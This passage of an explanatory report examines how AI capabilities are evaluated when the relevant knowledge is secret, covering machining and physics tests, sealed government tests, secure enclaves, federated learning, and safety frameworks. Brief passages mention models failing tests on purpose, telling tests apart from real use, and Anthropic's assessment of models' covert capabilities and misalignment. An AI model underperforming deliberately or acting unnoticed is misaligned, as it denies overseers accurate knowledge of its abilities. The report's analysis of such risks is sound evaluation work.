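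Most of the models misread the picture of the part, so they failed before they got to the machining. They missed holes and flat faces or described holes that weren't there. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features, and it did so in only about one attempt in four. Many of these models had scored as well as some human experts on MMMU, a benchmark for reasoning about images.

Gemini's plans were poor even when it had seen the part correctly. The part is more than ten times as long as it is wide, so it tends to bend away from the cutting tool or vibrate against it. The plans did not account for this. When Karvonen asked about vibration, Gemini suggested holding the far end with a tailstock, a common support for long parts, but the pressure could bow a rod this thin. Gemini also often proposed clamping one end of the part in a fixture and later drilling a hole through that end.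 It planned to turn the fixture by 90 degrees before drilling, but the fixture would still have been in the way.

Karvonen blames a lack of data. Machinists learn mostly from mentors, and he argues that they leave details undocumented because writing them all down would be impractical, not because they want to keep them secret. In his best example, a machinist makes a thin part by starting with a bar about four times as thick and cutting it to size in one deep pass. The usual guidelines recommend several light cuts, but with a single pass the uncut metal supports the rest.

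This explanation fits the thick bar well, but not the clamp. Someone who had never visited a workshop could see that the clamp covers the place where the hole should go, and Karvonen calls this a failure of spatial reasoning. More workshop records might not have prevented it. He also explained the thick-bar method in a few sentences, so people could have put it into words but had not bothered to write it down. His explanation is now on the public web, so a later model might recommend a thick bar because it understands machining or because it has read his post.

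The test involved one part and one judge, who compared the models' plans with his own. Karvonen did not report how other machinists would have done. The test shows that the models of early 2025 made serious mistakes on an ordinary job, but not how often they would do so on other parts.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released soon afterwards, seem to have seen the part more clearly but still planned it badly. No one appears to have published a retest with the models of late 2026, so the best evidence comes from related tests. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI reports 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a simulated robotics test, Anthropic reports 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found more consistent progress when models gave robots high-level commands than when they controlled the robots' movements directly.

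These results make it likely that a current model would describe the brass part correctly. They are weaker evidence that it would make a workable plan, since the high MMMU scores of 2025 predicted performance on this task poorly. But Karvonen's result is much too old to count as evidence that current models can't do the task.

### What practitioners can hand over

Karvonen could publish his test because nobody needed to keep the brass part secret. A drawing of a customer's engine might have made a harder test, but machinists usually have no right to publish one. The large benchmarks have the same limitation. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal information, or communication between people. They also gave the models each task's full context, and found that performance fell when they gave less context.

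Mazeika and colleagues bought work only from people who were "willing and authorized" to share it. They excluded projects that needed physical labour or contact with other people, and projects whose files their evaluators couldn't readily open. Of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work, 43 met their criteria and 23 appear in the final benchmark. Freelancers received an average of $41 for each sample of past work, which may be a fair price for a finished logo or floor plan, but nobody would sell a valuable manufacturing process for that amount.

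Each exclusion is sensible, but together they favour work that fits in a set of files and that its owner doesn't mind showing to strangers. Such work is also the easiest for AI developers to obtain for training. Scores on tasks from practitioners are therefore likely to overstate how well a model would do the rest of the job, though not in every case. A confidential spreadsheet, for example, may be no harder to use than a public one once the model has the file.

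The possible size of the error is easy to work out. Let s be the share of an occupation's tasks that practitioners can hand over, a the model's success rate on those tasks, and b its success rate on the rest. Its success rate across the whole job is

T = sa + (1 − s)b

Suppose s is 60%, the minimum digital share for an occupation in GDPval, and a is 85%, close to GPT-5.5's score. T then ranges from 51% if the model fails at everything else to 91% if it succeeds. The test can't narrow this range because it doesn't measure b. The true range is wider, since practitioners can't hand over all of their digital work. An engineer at a weapons company, for example, might work mostly on a computer but be free to share almost none of that work.

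People without an employer's secrets to protect also hold things back. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked theoretical physicists for research problems whose answers an AI system couldn't look up. Physicists build careers on publishing new results, so the team advised contributors to publish any important ones instead of donating them. The advice also ruled out problems from research the contributors planned to publish soon.

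Some contributors therefore supplied calculations from old notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had recently solved in a paper, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four. Chandra and colleagues describe the 50 problems as new but not pathbreaking. A specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of under $3 each. This is strong evidence that it can do difficult calculations, but the problems don't test whether it can choose which problem to work on. Chandra and colleagues consider that a separate skill and have found current agents weaker at it.

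### When the expert's answer is wrong

Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong for not matching the contributors' solutions. When the team went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in those solutions. After the contributors corrected the errors, all of these answers were right.

Errors in an answer key do the most damage to the scores of the best systems. Suppose a model gets a share p of the problems right, a share e of the key is wrong, and the model never happens to make the same mistake as the key. If the errors are spread evenly, its score is

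score = p(1 − e)

Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions were wrong. If four of the 50 were, e would be 8%. A perfect model would then score 92%, a loss of eight points, while a model that could solve half of the problems would score 46%, a loss of four. The errors would make the best model look less capable than it is and reduce its lead. Evaluators might also mistake the resulting ceiling on scores for a limit on what AI can do.

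Checking only the answers that a model appears to get wrong introduces a bias, because it finds cases in which the model was right and the key was wrong but misses cases in which both made the same mistake. The risk is small for these problems, because the answers are hard to guess and two separate calculations would rarely go wrong in exactly the same way. However, some contributors used AI tools to help solve their problems, so not all the solutions were fully independent of AI.

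The wording of a question can cause similar trouble. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two problems did not fully specify their mathematical conventions, so they changed the marking to accept the conventions the models had chosen. The one problem Astra failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

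They could correct these errors because the contributors were willing to discuss their solutions and could recalculate them. If a test is built from a company's trade secrets, outsiders may not be able to see the answer key, and the engineer who supplied it may not be allowed to explain it. If a model's answer differs from the key, an outside evaluator can't tell which is wrong. GDPval avoids fixed answers by having people compare two pieces of work, but if a grader prefers the wrong one, there is no incorrect solution for someone else to find later.

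An evaluator who can't get an answer from a practitioner might write the answer key from published sources. For Karvonen's brass part, a key based on the usual machining guidelines would call for several light cuts. A model that suggested starting with a thick bar and making one deep pass would lose points, even though experienced machinists use that method successfully.

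## Tests on data its owner will not release

Practitioners can sell evaluators only the tasks they are free to share. An owner who won't publish a dataset may still let others score AI models on it, as long as the questions stay secret. The simplest way to do this is to give the data to an organisation that both the owner and the model's developer trust.

### A government body that holds the test

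In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). A data provider submits a dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it (NIST, 2026). Developers submit models, which NIST runs and scores. The data provider learns how well leading models do its task, and developers learn how their models compare with others. Because the data stay private, developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident.

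Anyone who agrees to the rules can take part, but NIST will accept very few outside tests and models in the first of four phases. It will choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests. It hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually. A public leaderboard lists each model's name, task, score and margin of uncertainty.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tests, all using images. By August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, an unnamed open-source one from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

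| Field | What the model has to decide | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Whether part of a measurement shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Whether all of a set of genetic variants were correctly identified | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

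None of these tests covers chemical manufacturing, process control or weapons, but the first involves unwritten skill. Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and NIST describes adjusting them as partly an "art" that has relied on expert intuition. Experts labelled the test images, and they could do so without explaining how they recognise a double dot. A test built this way can measure a skill that nobody has put into words, although reading the image is only one part of adjusting the device.

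The genome result shows how hard it is to judge a hidden test. If the average error rate is, as its name suggests, the mean of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, a model that answered "yes" at random with probability r would score

(r + (1 − r)) / 2 = 0.5

The example model scored 0.56, which is significantly worse than guessing. It may have misinterpreted the question or relied on a misleading feature of the images, or some of the labels may be wrong. Because the images are not public, outsiders cannot inspect them to find the cause and depend on NIST and the data provider to investigate.

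Participants also have to trust NIST with their data and models. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified government material. That may satisfy a chemical company, but it rules out classified weapons data. NIST also warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

### A computer that neither side can inspect

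Some owners won't share their data with anyone, and developers rarely give outsiders a copy of a leading model. Evaluators therefore usually send their questions to the developer's computers. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that contracts and promises not to record the questions have long kept them confidential. But an evaluator can't easily check whether a developer has kept such a promise, and questions can leak into training data by accident.

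A secure enclave is hardware that lets two parties run a computation on their data without either seeing the other's. The chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key that even the computer's owner can't read. It also holds a secret number from the factory, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to, and only then sends in its data. Two millionaires could use an enclave to learn which is richer without revealing their bank balances. An enclave protects data through hardware and code that both sides have approved, whereas NNSA and Anthropic relied on people to decide which nuclear indicators they could share.

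In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a very small test in which GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential data. Each organisation supplied a fake version of its material so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it and sent the result to the researcher who had started the test.

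The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including just over one minute of computing. The participants learned that agreeing on a computation took much longer than running it, and they wanted a simpler sign that the system was secure, like the padlock in a web browser. The researcher could also see the model's full internal design, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had missed the central milestone because neither side had used anything confidential.

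Google and several partners have since used genuinely private material. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. One test used prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before. The other used prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute about harmful content in the local context. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, judged Gemini's responses to the AILuminate prompts. The report does not give Gemini's scores, so it is evidence that the arrangement can work for a small commercial model, but not about the model itself.

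The protection also had gaps, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. An enclave is normally secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together to break it. In these tests, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's services signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and the evaluators could not inspect it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the evaluators had to accept part of that claim on trust.

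The tests also ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many. Spreading a model over a cluster creates new risks, since the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about it. Processing speed is probably a smaller obstacle, because encryption slows the chips by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

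In *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the US agency NIST announced joint research with OpenMined on testing models when companies or governments must keep the data, model or benchmark confidential. The announcement lists intellectual property and national security among the reasons for confidentiality, so the work could eventually help test models' knowledge of both trade secrets and weapons. It reported no results.

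### Bad questions and repeated scores

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but doesn't make it a good test. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, writes that the benchmark's prompts are not real ones and that results vary considerably relative to a system's actual behaviour. AILuminate also measures how often a model's responses break the benchmark's safety guidelines. It therefore tests behaviour rather than capability, and no test run in an enclave has yet shown what a commercial model can do in a secret field.

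Mistakes in sealed tests are harder to find than those *TheoPhysEval* corrected with its contributors' help. A developer who can't see the questions can't dispute specific answers. The data's owner could check for errors, but has less reason to if the results look plausible.

Developers can also learn from a hidden test by taking it repeatedly. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the best. Some of the winner's lead in such a contest is luck. On a test with n questions, the typical random error in the score of a model that gets a share p right is

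√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model gets half of 400 questions right, the standard error of its score is 2.5 percentage points. The best score among 27 equally good versions will on average be about two standard errors too high, so a developer could report 55% for a model whose true accuracy is 50%, without seeing any of the questions. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to make the same mistakes.

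NIST plans to post results for every system that developers submit, which would stop a developer from hiding its 26 lower scores. A developer could still use the scores to adjust its next version. The road map mentions no limit on resubmissions, though the rules for each test might set one. In OpenMined's system, the evaluator and the developer must both approve every run, so the evaluator can refuse to keep scoring new versions. They can also agree that only the evaluator receives the results, but this gives the developer less reason to take part.

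### Learning together without pooling data

Federated learning, in which companies train a shared model without pooling their records, is the arrangement researchers have studied most closely for chemical companies. It raises the same questions about trust and incentives as testing on private data, though it does not by itself let outsiders test AI systems.

In Rittig and Kortmann's distillation simulation, five companies ran identical columns with different vapour flows. Four companies each had 192 records of how their column responded to changes, while the fifth had only two. Federated learning reduced the fifth company's prediction error by about 90%, to roughly the level it could have reached with 192 records of its own. However, the simulated columns behaved very similarly, while real plants differ in age, equipment and raw materials. Rittig and Kortmann say that researchers still need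 to test columns whose behaviour varies more.

In the neighbouring pharmaceutical industry, ten competing companies trained models together in a project called MELLODDY and improved their predictions of drug properties without exchanging data. In chemical engineering, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) used datasets from three independent plants to compare federated learning with training on pooled data and with training separately at each plant. Both projects aimed to build better models, and neither produced a test that outsiders could use.

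Participants have to trust one another to some extent. They exchange model parameters, and someone might be able to reconstruct the original data from these. Researchers have investigated whether this could reveal which molecules a drug company is studying. A participant could also deliberately send bad parameters to make its competitors' predictions worse. According to Rittig and Kortmann, nobody has studied such attacks on federated learning for chemical processes closely enough. In one of their simulations, the companies shared only part of the model, which reduces the risk but may also have made predictions somewhat less accurate.

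Rittig and Kortmann suggest in a single sentence that a similar arrangement could be used for testing, with each company running models on its own private test data and publishing only the scores. Medicine already does something like this through MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that evaluates AI models on patient data without the data leaving the institution that holds them. For chemical companies it is still only a suggestion. Outsiders would have to trust each company to choose fair questions, mark the answers correctly and publish disappointing results as well as good ones. They also couldn't compare scores between companies, because each would have used a different test.

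### Why a company would take part

Developers have fairly clear reasons to accept sealed tests. A good score is more convincing if the developer could not have seen the questions, and Isaac and colleagues argue that policymakers and businesses need benchmark results they can trust. Companies that own industrial data have less to gain. NIST offers them a careful measurement without the trouble of running a test, but it publishes the result, so competitors who contributed nothing also learn which model does the task best. The name of the task could also reveal to competitors what the company is working on.

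A company can get much of the benefit by testing an open-weight model on its own computers, without publishing the results. It cannot do this with models whose developers keep the weights private. An enclave could help there, but the company would still have no particular reason to publish the score. Its lawyers may also worry that sharing the data could weaken the data's protection as a trade secret.

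Federated learning rewards companies more directly, with a better model, but those with the most data tend to benefit least. In another simulation, Rittig and Kortmann divided about 18,000 public measurements of liquid mixtures among four imaginary companies. The company with 40% of the data reduced its prediction error by 24%, while the one with 10% reduced its error by 62%. A large manufacturer might reasonably be reluctant to help a smaller rival catch up.

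Paying companies according to what they contribute could make the exchange fairer, but data that nobody else may see is hard to price. Rittig and Kortmann note that economists have modeled such bargains among only a few competitors, and not for the chemical industry specifically. The Gemini tests don't help with this problem, because their private prompts came from MLCommons and a government institute, which already wanted to test AI models and had no manufacturing secrets to lose.

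## When a missing test is taken for a missing capability

Because companies and governments publish so little, many capabilities in secret fields have no public test. It is an easy mistake to be reassured by this and conclude that a model can't do something because no test has shown that it can. People often make the same mistake after a model fails a weak test.

### What has to be true

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examine this reasoning for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To check an existing model, evaluators list the ways it could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can't, they assume it is unlikely to be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this conclusion depends on several premises, three of which concern the model as it is now.

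One premise is that the tests cover the routes to harm. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify this for misuse by people, because they only have to find every route a malicious person would find. Justifying it is harder when that person works for a government, and harder still when the danger is an AI system acting by itself, since the system may find routes no human has considered.

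The reasoning also assumes that a model that fails the proxy would fail the real task, which is true only if the real task requires the skill the proxy measures. The tiny model that tuned controllers well for Shou and colleagues would probably do badly on a written exam on process control, so a failed exam would be poor evidence that a model can't tune a controller.

The remaining premise is that the elicitation was adequate. For misuse, this only requires evaluators to get more out of the model than an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be achievable if evaluators can use and further train a version without safety training, while the public can use only a monitored one.

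Secrecy weakens all three premises, but probably weakens the one about proxies most. Evaluators can find many broad routes to harm in public sources, and can improve elicitation with time, money and better access to the model. But they can't know that a skill is necessary unless they know how people do the real task and what shortcuts exist, which companies and governments conceal. OpenAI acknowledged such a gap when it wrote that its unclassified nuclear tests could not assess certain steps in weapons development.

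How much this matters depends on who might misuse the model. A newcomer doesn't know the secrets either, so an evaluator without them can still imitate what the newcomer would try. An insider or a government may know them and could give the model information the evaluator lacks, but they also need less help. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to do the work themselves than to get a model to do it, if the model is not much better than people. This is less reassuring if the model is better than their staff, or can do the same work cheaply and on a large scale.

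### Why tests give lower bounds

When a model completes a task, it has shown that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on its capabilities. A failure does not give an upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with other tools, more attempts or further training.

On CyberSecEval 2, a computer security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. The Naptime project then gave the same model a better harness, and the model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several. Anyone who had taken the original score as the model's limit would have underestimated its ability by a factor of at least 14.

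Other researchers could discover that mistake because the benchmark was public. Far fewer people can try to improve on a result from a classified laboratory or a company's private test, so a low score there may go unchallenged for longer.

A model can also learn a skill it lacks from material in the prompt (in-context learning). Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might therefore still reach the required level. This makes outside evaluators' lack of access to a plant's internal documents a bigger problem.

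The model might even fail on purpose. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Some researchers have proposed training a model on worked examples to bring out skills it is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for known software flaws, but not where nobody has examples to train on. They are referring to skills beyond human ability, but an evaluator without security clearance has much the same problem with skills that people keep secret.

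Upper bounds on capability are difficult to establish even in open fields. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. METR could not set a bound from these results and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

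METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it had made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. Its results also fitted the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic provided a little more evidence for the same conclusion. So evaluators can estimate a model's limits but not prove them. Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test never proves inability, but it can be good evidence of inability if the test was likely to reveal the capability.

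### How much a clean result should reassure

A worked example with invented numbers makes the difference clear. Suppose that, before any test, there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Let p be this starting chance, and let d be the chance that a test would reveal the capability if the model had it. Assume also that the test never gives a model credit for a capability it lacks. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the capability is

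P(capable | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

It may help to imagine 1,000 such models, of which 300 have the capability.

| Test | Capable models with a clean record | Incapable models with a clean record | Chance that a model with a clean record is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Weak test, d = 40% | 180 | 700 | about 20% |
| Strong test, d = 95% | 15 | 700 | about 2% |

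A negative result on the strong test nearly rules out the capability, while one on the weak test lowers the chance that the model has it by only about a third. Both results lead to the same statement, that "evaluators found no evidence of the capability". If nobody has run a test, the chance doesn't change.

A test can be weak even when each of its assumptions is fairly plausible. Suppose a test reveals a capability only if it covers the right route, a capable model would pass the proxy, and the elicitation is good enough. If each assumption independently has a 74% chance of being true, d is 0.74<sup>3</sup>, or about 40%. For d to reach 95%, each assumption would need a chance of more than 98%.

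More tests help only if they have different weaknesses. Five clean results from independent weak tests would lower the chance that the model has the capability from 30% to about 3%. But if all five tests would miss the capability for the same reason, they would lower it only to about 20%, the same as one test. Tests of secret fields are likely to share weaknesses because their builders depend on the same published sources.

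The hardest number to find is d. Measuring it requires models known to have the capability, and in a secret field there may be none, or their owners may not admit to having them. Readers who don't know d can't tell whether a clean result is closer to the second row of the table or the third.

### Scarce data as a reason to expect little

The strongest reply is that secrecy keeps training data from models as well as tests from evaluators. If nobody has published how a factory makes its best solvent, the method won't be in a language model's training data, and low competence is a fair starting guess. Someone who accepts this might set p, the chance of the capability before any test, at 5% instead of 30%. If the weak test then found no sign of the capability, that chance would fall to about 3%.

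This is a better argument than pointing to the lack of a test, because it gives a reason to think the model is incapable. Some evidence also supports it. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. Rittig and Kortmann's account of chemical engineering and Karvonen's machining test also fit this explanation.

A model may be able to work out an answer it has never read. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the unpublished physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. The methods for solving them were public, however, so the result is weaker evidence about fields whose methods are also secret. Similarly, the models that moved unfamiliar equipment in Booz Allen's laboratory probably relied heavily on computer skills, for which public training material is plentiful.

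The reply is therefore most convincing for facts that people can learn only by running a particular process, such as how Fogbank's makers got acceptable batches. It may be impossible to deduce such facts from published science. The reply is much less convincing for a task that mainly requires combining public facts from several disciplines, even if the people who normally do the task work in secret.

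A low starting guess about a model's capability also doesn't apply when an engineer gives the model a confidential manual, or when a company or government trains a model on its own records.

The guess also needs regular revision, because a new version of a model can succeed where the last one failed, as Claude Mythos Preview did on the UK AI Security Institute's industrial range. Developers sometimes hope to anticipate such changes by testing for simpler "precursor" skills. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet show that these skills must appear before the more advanced ones, or that the gap will be long enough for evaluators to notice. Both kinds of skill could appear together if they had a common cause.

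### Reading too much into a high score

The opposite error is to treat a high score on a proxy as evidence of practical danger. A test result gives a lower bound on the model's ability at the task it completed. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a system correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard set, evaluators can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from standard sets.

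Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proxy is much easier than the real task, so that 95% of capable models pass it but 60% of incapable ones do too. If the starting chance that a model is capable is 30%, a pass raises it to only about 40%, while a failure lowers it to about 5%. The same test can therefore be good at ruling out a capability but poor at confirming it.

Bengio and colleagues find that pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. One example is the gap between models' virology exam scores and the results of the Active Site laboratory trial. A high DualChem score could mislead in the same way.

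Overestimating danger can also do harm. A developer might block ordinary chemistry questions and make its model less useful to students and manufacturers. But in 2025, several developers sensibly added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They did not claim to have shown that the models could do this, so it would be a mistake to cite the safeguards later as proof that the models were dangerous.

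### Thresholds that nobody has defined

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. A typical framework names a level of capability at which the company will add safeguards, and the company tests its models to see whether they have reached it. If a model scores below that level, the company treats the result as a reason to proceed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

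Eight of the companies scored 10% or less for setting measurable capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. Companies could therefore disagree about whether the 1.2-fold uplift in the Active Site trial's cell culture task was meaningful, and a company that had not chosen a number beforehand could decide after seeing the result.

The frameworks also have gaps in coverage. Stelling and colleagues found that no company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for explaining why they had left some risks out. Cohere did explain why it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, saying that studies of their likelihood were limited in "methodological maturity and transparency". Immature research is a poor reason to leave a risk out of a safety plan,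 though it may be a good reason not to rely on the available tests. Public research on nuclear weapons is likely to stay immature whether or not the danger grows, because so much of the evidence is classified.

Companies give elicitation little attention after the initial tests. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more capable or it becoming easier to get more out of a model. A model that was safely below a threshold in January could be above it by June if someone writes a better harness.

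Some companies have set numerical limits. OpenAI set one threshold for self-improving AI at a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. xAI said it wanted to prevent harm that caused more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Such numbers make later changes easier to spot, but xAI's describe an outcome, so evaluators would still need to work out which test result should cause alarm. In a field without a good test, a precise threshold could also give a false impression of knowledge.

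Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, describes updated thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research.

Vague thresholds could also make the law harder to enforce. California's SB-53 requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had ignored a "meaningful uplift" threshold if the company had never defined the term.

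Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list the premises behind their tests and justify them to independent experts. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, development would have to stop. Developers could withhold details that could alert malicious people to new methods. The list alone would be valuable, because it would expose cases in which a company had treated an untested capability as absent. The rule about stopping is much more demanding, since Barnett and Thiergart believe developers cannot currently justify many of the premises, and a strict regulator might therefore have to halt most frontier development. For nuclear weapons, the experts would also need security clearances, and the public would have to trust a judgement that it couldn't check.

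### METR and the argument from limited capabilities

In its latest risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argued in part that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning skill at acting without being noticed. It listed as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed.

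METR staff examined that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

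This argument is more careful than "no test has shown it". METR had itself tested Mythos 5, seen it make mistakes on difficult work, and knew how it compared with earlier models. But METR had written in June that its tests could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Its October conclusion is therefore an informed estimate, which is how Jurkovic and colleagues presented it.

The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

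A later review shows that evaluators and developers can still disagree even with better access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

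An argument from limited capabilities has to be made again for each stronger model, and it applies only to capabilities someone has examined. The October review was about harm from a model's own misaligned actions, so its reference to limited capabilities is not evidence that the same models know little about making chemicals or designing weapons.
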